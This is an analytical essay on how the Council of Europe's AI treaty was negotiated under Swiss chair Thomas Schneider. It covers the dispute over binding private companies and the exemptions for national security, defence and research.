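# Switzerland's role in drafting the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI

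## The treaty, the committee that wrote it and its Swiss chair

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on artificial intelligence (AI), treaty no. 225, is the first international treaty on AI that binds the states that ratify it. Its full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's foreign ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024, after two years of talks chaired by Thomas Schneider of Switzerland. As chair, Schneider had to serve every delegation equally, while a separate Swiss delegation argued for its government's positions. Switzerland signed the finished text on 27 March 2025.

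The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. Switzerland joined in 1963. The Council is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states are members. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. States outside Europe can join many of its other treaties, and several have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Council officials often cited as a precedent for an AI treaty.

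A framework convention sets out what states must achieve and lets them choose how. David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, compared this to requiring every country to keep a cat that catches mice, whatever its colour or the length of its tail. He made the comparison on a panel held a month after the convention was adopted, transcribed in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024).

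The treaty sets out seven principles that apply to an AI system from design to decommissioning: human dignity and autonomy, equality, privacy, transparency and oversight, accountability, reliability, and safe innovation. States must also provide remedies. Where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person must be able to get enough information to contest the decision and must have an authority to complain to. States must assess the risks and impacts of AI systems, with more effort where harm is more serious or more likely, and must report on what they have done to a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that have joined. The treaty creates no new human rights and no duties specific to general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots. In the slides of a lecture in Luxembourg, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence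 and Human Rights*, Schneider (2024) called the treaty "essentially technology neutral", so a state has to apply the same general principles to a chatbot as to a program that sorts benefit claims.

### From feasibility study to signature

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, set up an Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces the committee's work, drawing on interviews with people involved in the talks. A feasibility study of December 2020 favoured a new binding treaty over voluntary rules or changes to older treaties. A public consultation in the spring of 2021 drew 260 responses, and respondents already disagreed about whether to regulate companies directly. In December 2021 the CAHAI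 submitted a list of possible elements for the framework and dissolved.

Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began its mandate on 1 January 2022 and first met in Rome that April. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the committee elected Schneider chair, recommended unanimously that the instrument be legally binding and open to states outside the organisation, and told him to write a draft. His "zero draft" went out on 30 June.

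The European Commission then delayed the negotiations. It had proposed the EU's own AI law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and did not want a treaty to settle questions that EU legislators had not yet decided. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* relays reporting by the news outlet Euractiv, which learned of a letter in August 2022 in which the Commission told EU governments to refrain from engaging further in the negotiations. At the CAI's September session, the EU delegation announced that neither the Commission nor any EU state could take an official position on the draft until the Commission had a negotiating mandate, though they could ask questions. That left 27 of the 46 voting members without a position during the first discussion of the text. Eight civil society groups protested in a joint statement, which CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not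 to delay development* summarises. Hoxtell concludes from the interviews that Commission officials slowed the talks on purpose. EU governments granted the mandate in November 2022. Schneider dates the start of the negotiations proper to January 2023, while Hoxtell dates it to that spring.

The mandate removed the formal obstacle, but the treaty still had to wait for the AI Act. In January 2023 the aim was to have a text by November. By June, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that the September plenary, which should have endorsed the final text, had been dropped and that the timetable now followed the Act's. Participants in the talks still disagree about whether the wait was necessary. Mario Hernández Ramos, the law professor who led Spain's delegation, argues that there would have been no treaty without the Act, since EU states could accept loose wording on companies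 because their own companies would face the Act anyway. Fairchild answered "No" to the same question, on the grounds that European law is of no interest to Canada when it signs an international treaty. Fairchild is surely right on the law, but Hernández Ramos gives a more convincing account of the bargaining, because a committee that worked by consensus could hardly finish while more than half its members were holding back.

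The text went through three readings. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists a revised zero draft, made public in February 2023, as the starting point for the detailed work. A consolidated working draft followed in July, after the first reading, and another draft in December, after the second. The CAI agreed on the final text on 14 March 2024, at its tenth meeting. The ministers adopted it on 17 May and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, when Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed. The convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

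### What the chair could do

Schneider had worked in internet diplomacy for nearly twenty years before he took the job. He holds the title of ambassador and is a vice-director of OFCOM, Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, where he heads international relations. The OECD's speaker biography, *Thomas Schneider*, lists his earlier posts. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee through which governments advise ICANN, the body that manages the internet's domain names. In that role he negotiated a compromise among governments over the end of US government oversight of ICANN's core functions. This was good practice for Strasbourg, where he would again have to reconcile American and European governments without being able to outvote either. He has also been a vice-chair of the OECD's committee on the digital economy, chaired the Council of Europe's committee on media and the information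 society in 2018 and 2019, and sat on the steering bureau of the CAHAI.

He chaired the CAI until September 2024 and then served as vice-chair under Hernández Ramos. After the committee closed at the end of 2025, he continued to promote the treaty abroad, including at the AI Impact Summit in India.

His two roles overlapped on paper at the start, when the list of participants for the Rome meeting named him both as chair and as Switzerland's head of delegation, alongside a legal adviser from the Swiss foreign ministry. Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, a critical article from early 2024, also blurs the two roles by calling him the "Swiss chief negotiator", which describes a delegate's job rather than a chair's.

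The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gives a committee's chair modest formal powers. The organisation's secretary general draws up the agenda in close consultation with the chair, and the committee adopts it. The chair decides the order in which proposals come to a vote if there is doubt. A proposal from an observer can go to a vote only if a member state sponsors it. A more important clause says that ad hoc committees, such as the CAI, take no decisions by voting except on procedure. They make recommendations unanimously or, if that proves impossible, by majority with the dissenting opinions attached. A chair therefore has to look for wording that nobody will block. The clause also made it less of a disadvantage for observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan that they could speak in the CAI but not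 vote, at least as long as the members wanted them to sign the treaty.

Schneider had more influence through the drafting, because writing compromise proposals gave him some say in where the delegations might settle. The committee had asked him for the first text, and the working draft of July 2023 combined provisions that the delegations had provisionally agreed with proposals that he and the secretariat, the Council's permanent staff, had written. It is hard to tell how much of the wording was his own, since the committee's bureau credited the secretariat with the revised zero draft.

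The chair described his job more modestly, telling Swissinfo that he was a moderator and service provider and was not allowed to express an opinion. When in doubt, he would rather add an amendment to the document, even one he was sure would never win a majority. This is sensible in a consensus body, because a delegation whose proposal appears in the document can tell its government that it tried. He was still accused of leaning towards the American side, an accusation tied to the dispute over private companies.

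### The closed drafting group

When the CAI met in September 2022, it had a draft but no procedure for negotiating it. Some delegations wanted a small drafting group, while others wanted several working groups in parallel, which sceptics thought would be too hard to coordinate. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on that session, the committee set up a single drafting group, which was made up of potential parties to the treaty and reported to the plenary. Only states and the EU could become parties, so this rule excluded the non-governmental organisations, academics and companies that the CAI had admitted as observers. As worded, it also excluded bodies such as UNESCO and the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly.

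The minutes do not name the delegations that asked for this. Euractiv, citing anonymous sources, reported in January 2023 that the request came from the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public. It also reported that the committee had never formally decided the matter and that the secretariat, under American pressure, had recorded the proposal in the minutes as a decision. The claim about the request is plausible, since observers who had followed the process also blamed non-member states, and officials told Hoxtell that leaks of negotiating positions were one reason for meeting without outsiders. The claim about the minutes is hard to reconcile with the documents, because the decision appears in the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) of 23 September, the last day of the session, and the committee adopted that list before the session ended.

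The excluded groups objected just before the drafting began. On the evening of 4 January 2023, the secretariat received a letter from AlgorithmWatch, Homo Digitalis, Fair Trials, the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, the Istanbul Bar Association and the conference that represents international NGOs at the Council. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to observe. The next day the bureau, which Schneider chaired, advised against reopening the question. A week later the groups repeated their request in the plenary, and four member states spoke in favour of letting them observe more closely. The committee did not change its decision, which would have required two thirds of the votes cast.

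The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session describes a procedure for involving observers that Schneider proposed and the committee endorsed. A plenary would precede every meeting of the drafting group, and observers could comment and propose wording there. The group would then meet without them. Within a few days, everyone would receive the new text with reasons for the changes, and could respond in writing or at the next plenary.

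This worked less well in practice. Hoxtell found that the drafting group's documents were confidential, so organisations could not consult their own members about them. Deadlines were short, and groups often repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure someone had noticed them. They did win some things, including Article 16's requirement to assess impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and language on environmental impact in the treaty's explanatory report. But participants told Swissinfo that non-governmental groups could not undo a compromise once governments had reached it in private.

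Marc Rotenberg of the Centre for AI and Digital Policy, a US think tank, was the most persistent critic. He called the exclusion a "red flag" and "a bad start". In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), he, Merve Hickok and Karine Caunes argued that the Council had followed the precedent of the Cybercrime Convention of 2001, a treaty about police cooperation, when it should have followed that of its modernised data protection convention, where civil society had taken part in the process. Swissinfo repeats the comparison but dates "Convention 108+" to January 1981, which is the date of the original Convention 108. The comparison holds only for Convention 108+, the version amended by a protocol of 2018.

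Schneider replied that "the delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in", and argued that only there can they find a compromise and convince their governments that they gave everything. The concern is reasonable, since a delegate who concedes something in front of an audience may have to defend the concession at home before getting anything in return. But it is a stronger argument against letting the groups negotiate than against their fallback request, which was to watch in silence. The remaining argument against silent observers is that they might leak the discussions, and Euractiv still published accounts of them after the talks moved behind closed doors. The Swiss government, whose delegation had a different role from the chair's, had asked in its written comments of September 2022 for the draft to be made public.

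### The case for a treaty open to the world

Schneider wanted a treaty that states on every continent could join, and he said so during and after the talks. Most AI systems come from countries outside the EU, many of them outside Europe, so a treaty among Europeans would not cover the countries where developers build most of the technology. A text that considered only Europe's interests would give other countries no reason to sign, and Europe would remain a "closed club". Negotiators therefore had to allow for other legal systems and cultures. At the EuroDIG panel, he acknowledged "hard fights" over this with those who preferred a treaty built on the European Convention on Human Rights and its court, and said that he and the secretariat had both been convinced that the treaty should be global.

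He also told Swissinfo that the global approach was part of his mandate. The mandate's wording only partly supports this. It instructs the CAI to "establish an international negotiation process" and to consult international partners "to ensure a global view of the subject". This falls short of calling for a global treaty, and Swissinfo was right that nothing in the text calls for as many signatures as possible. The mandate does include "conducive to innovation", another phrase Schneider relied on. It also requires the framework to be based on the Council of Europe's own standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and nothing in it suggests that those standards should give way if they deter a potential signatory.

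The committee's own actions better justify Schneider's push for broad participation. At the first meeting, in Rome, all its members had agreed that the treaty should be open to interested non-member states. In September 2022 non-European delegations pressed for a text that reflected more than a European point of view, and the EU delegation, despite its delays, spoke of an instrument "with a potential global reach". Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among the EU states that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. Schneider was pushing in a direction that most delegations had already chosen, though a chair who takes sides on a treaty's purpose can hardly avoid affecting the argument over individual articles.

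Eleven states from outside the organisation took part: the United States, Canada, five Latin American countries (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not. The broad participation made the treaty less precise. Hernández Ramos said that Spain would have liked a specific bill of rights for AI but settled for very general principles, because several governments had no national law on AI yet and would not accept having one set by treaty.

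## How far the treaty binds private companies

The delegations disagreed most sharply about whether the treaty should cover companies. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), which Schneider prepared with the secretariat for the first reading, covered AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Fourteen months later the CAI agreed on a text that obliges every state to apply the treaty to its public bodies and lets each state decide whether to apply it to companies.

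### From one rule to a choice

The United States wanted the treaty to bind public bodies only. At a plenary in Strasbourg around the beginning of June 2023, its delegation presented a refined version, the opt-in. According to Euractiv, which saw the wording, each state would have to apply the treaty to AI systems used "by or on behalf of the Party". It could declare, on joining or later, how much further the treaty should reach. A state that declared nothing would leave its companies out. This is unusual, since a state that dislikes part of a treaty normally joins the whole treaty and publicly declares an exception.

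The next draft contained no opt-in. In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 7 July, the scope article applied to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Unlike the January draft, it did not expressly mention private actors, but it did not exclude them. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal by the chair and the secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed.

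The committee did discuss it that autumn, without agreeing. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, after the second reading, offered three versions of the scope article:

- Option A kept July's general rule.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and "entities acting on their behalf". For all other private entities, states would undertake "to take appropriate steps".
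- Option C covered everyone in principle but set different duties in the chapter on implementation. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for public bodies, and would address the risks from private ones "progressively".

None of these options used a declaration, so none matched the form of the American proposal. Option B came close to the proposal in substance, and the final article resembles Option B more than the other two.

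The third reading was supposed to settle how far the treaty would bind private companies, but the plenary of 23 to 26 January 2024 ended in stalemate. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's briefing, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. Only the United Kingdom had a vote, but the threat worked because most delegations wanted these countries to join the treaty.

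By then the European side had its own fallback, the opt-out. Under this proposal, according to Swissinfo, the treaty would bind public bodies and companies alike, but a state could exempt its companies for a time, with a review after a few years. A government could already spare its companies under the opt-in by saying nothing, whereas the opt-out would require it to announce the exemption. An insider told Swissinfo that such an announcement would make the Americans "the bad boys", and that they therefore preferred to lower the standard for everybody.

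### The arguments on each side

American negotiators made clear from the start that they could accept binding rules only for the public sector. Hoxtell, relying on interviews, attributes this mainly to domestic law. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could act only through powers it already had, and its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. The negotiators could also accept rules for companies working for those agencies, because Congress had already given the executive authority over them. Only Congress could have fulfilled a commitment covering the rest of industry.

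Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also argued that conventions of this kind traditionally protect citizens against interference by the state, not against threats from private parties. Rotenberg replied that with AI, private companies pose the greatest threat. The argument from tradition is also weaker than it sounds, because the treaty would have placed its duties on states in any case. International law already obliges states to "respect, protect, and fulfil" human rights, as the explanatory report published with the treaty recalls (Council of Europe, 2024), and protecting people includes protecting them from one another.

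US industry groups also lobbied against any binding standards for private companies, writing to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, during the deadlocked plenary. They warned that such standards would endanger American leadership in AI and complained that the EU had already passed technology laws that discriminated against US companies. Swissinfo interprets the American position as a reaction to such pressure. The letter cannot explain the opt-in proposal, which came almost eight months earlier, though there may have been earlier lobbying out of public view. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the other companies that attended the CAI were fairly quiet there. Hoxtell found that they expected a treaty of general principles with no direct duties for them, and that their attendance dropped considerably after the July draft.

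The European Commission argued that AI can damage human rights whoever uses it and that a treaty limited to the public sector would do too little. It wanted the text to show that companies have responsibilities, even if states could choose how to enforce them. The opt-out also matched the AI Act, which sets duties for public and private bodies.

Civil society groups made the same case more bluntly. Angela Müller of the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch said regulation would be a "blank check for Big Tech" if it did not protect people from harm by private companies. More than 90 organisations and academics, several of them Swiss, signed an open letter asking for the treaty to cover both the public and private sectors. One Swiss signatory, Tarek Naguib of Humanrights.ch, welcomed a treaty that was not exclusively European, but thought that exempting companies would signal that human rights were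 open to compromise.

Many EU governments nevertheless cared more about wide membership than about strict rules for companies. Besides Germany, France and Spain, Hoxtell names the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania, and the Commission itself wanted a treaty that many states would join. They could accept weaker rules because, as Hernández Ramos pointed out, the AI Act would bind their companies anyway, and EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the treaty. A weak clause on companies would therefore do very little harm to people in Germany or Spain. It could do more harm in countries without such a law, such as Switzerland.

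### The Swiss delegation and the charge against the chair

According to Swissinfo, the Swiss delegation favoured the opt-in and was an ally of the United States on this point. The article gives no reasons, and a public explanation from the Swiss government is hard to find. One plausible reason is that Switzerland, like the United States, had no general AI law through which to apply the treaty to companies. The preference also fits the government's later plans, since *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, an overview from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), describes the treaty as applying primarily to state actors.

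Unlike the delegation, Schneider was not entitled to take a side, because he was the chair, but Euractiv reported that he had. In the passage that Swissinfo quotes, unnamed "sources familiar with the discussions" said that he and the secretariat were not neutral, but were "pushing for the arguments of the US and other observer countries" and putting aside arguments that contradicted them. Schneider called the accusation unfair and said, "All sides accuse me of not giving their position enough attention."

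The evidence for the charge is weak. The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they came from delegations that were losing the argument, and the quoted passage does not describe any specific action by Schneider. The published drafts also count against the charge. His January 2023 text expressly covered companies. His July text, written about a month after the Americans presented the opt-in, omitted it and did not distinguish between public and private users. Schneider's written proposals as chair therefore went further than the position Swissinfo later attributed to the Swiss delegation.

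The drafts don't show how Schneider ran the closed meetings, and they show little about the last months of the talks, when the pressure to compromise was greatest. His own reply doesn't help much, because a chair can receive complaints from every side and still favour one of them. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the secretariat was indulging the American idea for the sake of broad participation. One anonymous source suggested that the Council hoped Washington would pay for promoting the treaty, as it does for the Budapest Convention. The evidence supports only that Schneider and the secretariat badly wanted the United States to join, which Schneider said openly, and that this gave American objections extra weight.

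Euractiv also offered a theory about motive. Alain Berset, a former Swiss interior minister, was then a leading candidate for Secretary General of the Council of Europe, and a diplomatic success for Switzerland might help him. Berset refused to comment. Schneider said that he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years, and that Berset "probably wouldn't even recognise me". Berset won the post in June 2024, but nothing published connects his candidacy to any decision by the chair. The theory also holds only if a successful treaty meant one that included the United States, and many people in Strasbourg already believed that for reasons unrelated to Berset.

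### What Article 3 requires

Neither side had changed its position when the final round of negotiations began in March 2024. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes the United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, as still trying to exclude companies from the treaty. The committee then agreed on a two-part rule, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as Article 3(1).

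Under subparagraph (a), each state "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, subparagraph (b) requires each state to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose, which is to keep AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

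A state can meet the duty in Article 3(1)(b) either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. The state must declare its choice to the Secretary General when it signs or ratifies the treaty.

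A state can also change its declaration "at any time". The explanatory report shows that the drafters expected states that had not applied the treaty to companies to develop their approach as their regulation evolved. But a new government could also move in the other direction, replacing full application with "other appropriate measures" by sending a new declaration, without leaving the treaty. The main limit is that a state may not use its choice to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

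Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in prevailed, while *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, describes a "get-out clause for the private sector", which sounds more like an opt-out. Neither label fits exactly. The opt-in that Swissinfo described in early 2024 would have let governments "seek to ensure" adequate measures for companies, and the final text made this a duty. The Commission also won a requirement that states declare their choice, which keeps some of the opt-out's transparency. But the Americans got what they needed on the main point, because no state has to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to its companies. A state that declines can say that it is taking other measures, without using the word "exemption".

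Few states have yet had to choose how to apply the treaty to private companies. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, listed three Article 3 declarations by mid-2026 in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway undertook to apply the treaty's obligations to private actors. The EU, which ratified in May 2026, did the same and said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Switzerland and the United States signed without a declaration and can wait until they ratify to make one. The compromise secured a US signature, but the treaty will not bind the United States until it ratifies. That may take a long time, because ratification needs two thirds of the Senate, and Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely under the Trump administration.

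### One hiring program, three users

Staff recruitment is a good test of these rules because the explanatory report lists it among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. Suppose a program ranks job applicants and rejects those with low scores. A public office uses it to hire clerks, a recruitment firm uses it under contract to screen candidates for that office, and a private bank uses it to hire its own staff.

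| Who uses the program | Opt-in | Opt-out | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public office | Treaty applies | Treaty applies | Treaty applies |
| Firm screening for that office | Treaty applies | Treaty applies | Treaty applies |
| Private bank | Treaty applies only if the state extends it to companies | Treaty applies unless the state exempts its companies | State must address the risks, and declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take other measures |

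A contractor's position under the treaty depends on its client. When a recruitment firm screens candidates for a public office, it acts on the state's behalf, and the explanatory report expressly mentions contracts and public procurement. If the firm runs the same program for a bank, it is an ordinary private actor.

If the bank rejects an applicant, the applicant's protection under the treaty depends on the country. In a state that has made Norway's choice, the government must extend the treaty's remedies to people whose rights the bank's program significantly affects. In a state that has made Ukraine's choice, the government must still address the risk that the program discriminates, but it could rely on existing equality law or a voluntary code for employers. The applicant might then never learn how the program reached its score. An applicant rejected by the public office would have the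 stronger safeguards in both countries, although the program and the harm are the same.

### The Parliamentary Assembly's objection

PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, objected to this difference in treatment. The Assembly must give an opinion on a Council treaty before the ministers adopt it, and it approved this one unanimously in April 2024, on a report by Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir of Iceland. It welcomed the treaty as a whole but argued that, because many AI systems come from private companies, "a differentiated approach for the private sector creates a significant loophole". It urged all member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify, and hoped that the Conference of the Parties would interpret the text dynamically. The ministers kept the choice in the treaty when they adopted it a month later.

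One can reply to the Assembly that Article 3(1)(b) is itself binding. According to the explanatory report, a state must adopt or maintain measures against the risks from companies, not merely acknowledge them. A state that did nothing about private AI would therefore be in breach. Article 24 also requires each state to report on these measures within two years of joining, just as it must report on its public sector.

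The treaty does not exclude companies altogether, as some critics claimed, but the Parliamentary Assembly's narrower complaint that it treats the public and private sectors unequally remains unanswered. A public office's use of AI is subject to specific duties on transparency, remedies and risk assessment, while a government can choose its own measures for a private company such as a bank. If the government chose a voluntary code that few employers followed, it could still argue that it had addressed the risk. The other parties could question this in the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on how states apply the treaty.

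## The exclusions for national security, defence and research

The treaty binds public authorities whatever a state decides about its companies, but Article 3 contains exclusions for national security, research and development, and national defence. Each exclusion has a different legal effect, so whether the treaty covers an AI system can depend on who uses it and why.

### What the treaty leaves out

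Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty. The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so there was little to negotiate. According to the treaty's explanatory report, other international law can still cover military AI.

Article 3(2) makes the national security exclusion optional. Under the text published by the Council of Europe, a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, so a government may still apply it to its intelligence service. In its proposal for EU ratification, the European Commission (2025) describes these activities as "excluded from the scope", which obscures that choice. The clause also comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with applicable international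 law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes.

The exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, regardless of who carries it out. A company working for an intelligence service can fall under the exemption. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the treaty still covers the civilian ones. It also covers ordinary police work, even against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake.

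Article 3(3) temporarily excludes research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless developers test a system in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Even during research, the treaty's provisions on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks still apply. Once a system is in use, its design and development must in principle comply with the treaty as well, so a state could not excuse a discriminatory program on the grounds that the fault arose during research.

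Negotiators disagreed less about research than about companies or security. Civil society groups wanted obligations from the earliest stages, and some called for mandatory impact assessments during design. Officials told Hoxtell that the treaty should focus on use and deployment, where the risks to rights materialise, and they feared that rules on research would stifle innovation. The draft of December 2023 still contained one proposal to cover research expressly and another to leave it to domestic law. The officials' argument fails when developers test a system on the public, but the treaty covers such tests, so the final clause is a fair compromise.

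### From a ground for restriction to an exemption

Schneider's first text excluded defence but not national security. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) allowed a state to cite security, among other grounds, to restrict certain procedural rights, such as the right to learn that an AI system had played a part in a decision. The restriction had to have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The European Convention on Human Rights similarly accepts security as a reason for limiting some rights, and a court can examine whether the reason is good enough.

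In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft* (2022), Japan asked what "national defense" meant compared with the broader "national security". It also doubted that anyone could sharply separate military from civilian purposes while a dual-use system was still being designed. The final treaty deals with defence and security in separate paragraphs but defines neither.

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated January, again excluded only defence. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) dropped that exclusion from its scope article, which now excluded only research, and instead mentioned security and defence at the start of its chapter on principles. States could make exceptions on those grounds only where their domestic law and international obligations already allowed them. Both the scope article and this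 wording were still only proposals by Schneider and the secretariat.

The second reading replaced that approach with a set of competing exemptions. The draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023 restored a separate exclusion for defence and offered four versions of a security clause. They differed in how much a state could exempt and on what terms:

| Version | What the state could do | Which security interests | Limits |
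|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the treaty to AI systems that protect them | "Essential" ones, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence | Only "if" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |
| Option A2 | Not apply the treaty to activities that "seek to protect" them | "Essential" ones, with the mention of intelligence still in dispute | Only "if" the activities comply with international law |
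| Option B | Take the measures that it "determines are necessary" | Any | Consistency with its obligations under international law |
| Option C | Restrict the application of the treaty's provisions where the activities are necessary | "Essential" ones | Only "if" the activities comply with international law |
| Final text | Not apply the treaty to activities "related to" their protection | Any | "With the understanding that" the activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions |

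Option C was closest to the earlier drafts because it required the activity to be necessary. Option B gave governments the most discretion, since each would have decided for itself what its security needed.

The final text follows Option A but is looser in several places. It drops the word "essential" and requires only that an activity be "related to" the protection of security. The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may matter most. Under Option A, a state that used a security system to violate human rights would have lost the exemption and so could have breached the AI treaty as well. Under the final wording, other states could still argue that the exemption depends on lawful conduct, but the text no longer makes this clear. The explanatory report states that security activities "must nevertheless" comply with international law, but it attributes that duty to other human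 rights treaties and is not an authoritative interpretation of this one.

### The American and European positions

The December draft does not name the delegations behind the four options, and the drafting group met in private. The best account of the dispute comes from Hoxtell's interviews. They indicate that the United States argued for covering national security but wanted private companies left out, while the European Commission wanted companies covered and insisted on excluding national security.

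American officials reportedly reasoned that any government might ask to join the treaty. If it covered security, a country such as China could not join without accepting limits on how its security agencies used AI. They also thought that states which respect human rights should not make exceptions for themselves in the name of security. Hoxtell attributes this reasoning to two unnamed interviewees, a government participant in the talks and a civil society representative. This is thin evidence for a position that few would expect from the United States, though the two came from different sides of the process.

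The Commission had less choice. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. Member states objected because the EU treaties leave national security to them. The final Act excludes military, defence and national security purposes. The member states then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention. Hoxtell reports that the United States eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position.

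The AI Act has a similar exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or security purposes, but the treaty lets each state decide whether to use its security exemption. The treaty's exemption also includes the understanding about human rights and democratic institutions. Hoxtell counts that language as a victory for civil society, based on the civil society interviewee's account. The groups may well have helped, but all four December options already referred to international human rights law, so governments were putting up little resistance to the idea by then.

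Switzerland's view of the clause is unknown. The general comments that open its September 2022 submission do not mention security or defence. This omission reveals little, because the draft the delegation had at the time contained no security exemption. In those comments, Switzerland asks for a treaty that builds on existing international law and, where appropriate, sets specific requirements for government use of AI. No later public statement by the delegation on the clause appears to be available.

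In February 2024, while the security clause was still being negotiated, Schneider told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that the treaty would send a "clear signal" against practices that undermine democracy. ANSA described these practices as ranging from the amplification of disinformation to mass surveillance. Neither this statement nor his early drafts show which version of the clause he preferred. He wrote the drafts as chair, for the whole committee to amend.

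### Could ordinary surveillance pass as security?

Critics feared that governments would label surveillance or border control as national security and so escape the treaty. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), circulated during the final weeks of the talks, called on governments to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions" for security and defence. AlgorithmWatch's Swiss branch was among the signatories. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, described the groups' worry as a "double blow" of weak rules for companies and a broad exemption for security.

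Some of the criticism overstates what the clause allows. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) also calls it a blanket exemption, but quotes it as covering the protection of "national interests". The treaty refers to national *security* interests, which are much narrower. The explanatory report lists immigration, asylum procedures, border control and policing among the uses of AI that could lead to human rights violations. The treaty covers these activities by default, and a government cannot exempt them simply by assigning them to a security agency.

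The critics are right, however, that the treaty does little to prevent misuse of the national security exclusion. It does not define national security or specify who decides whether a state has invoked it honestly. Other states could raise a doubtful case in the Conference of the Parties, but only if they knew about it, and a government that considers a surveillance program exempt has no obvious reason to report on it. The preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" but imposes no duties of its own.

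The main reply is that security agencies remain bound by human rights law. The treaty creates no new human rights, so on this view an exemption from it leaves existing protections unchanged. Schneider also said that the treaty creates no new human rights when he spoke at *AI Governance Day*, an event held by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, though he was not discussing this clause.

This is a strong reply for the Council's 46 members, all of which are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone in Switzerland who believes that the intelligence service has violated their privacy can go to the Swiss courts and then to the European Court of Human Rights, where the government cannot use the AI treaty's exemption as a defence. The Court allows governments some latitude on security, but it can still review whether a measure was lawful, necessary and proportionate.

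Even in Europe, though, the exclusions leave people with less protection. The AI treaty requires states to assess risks in advance and to give affected people enough information to contest a decision. A human rights court usually becomes involved only after someone complains, and a person who never learns that a program flagged them may find it hard to complain.

The reply is much weaker outside Europe, as civil society groups pointed out before the December options appeared. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by the Council's conference of international NGOs (CINGO), noted that the European Convention would not bind the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel or Mexico. CINGO proposed either leaving security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it against rights, or mentioning it only as a ground for lawful,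 necessary and proportionate restrictions. ECNL, which represented CINGO in the CAI, lists the Swiss group Digitale Gesellschaft among the paper's endorsers.

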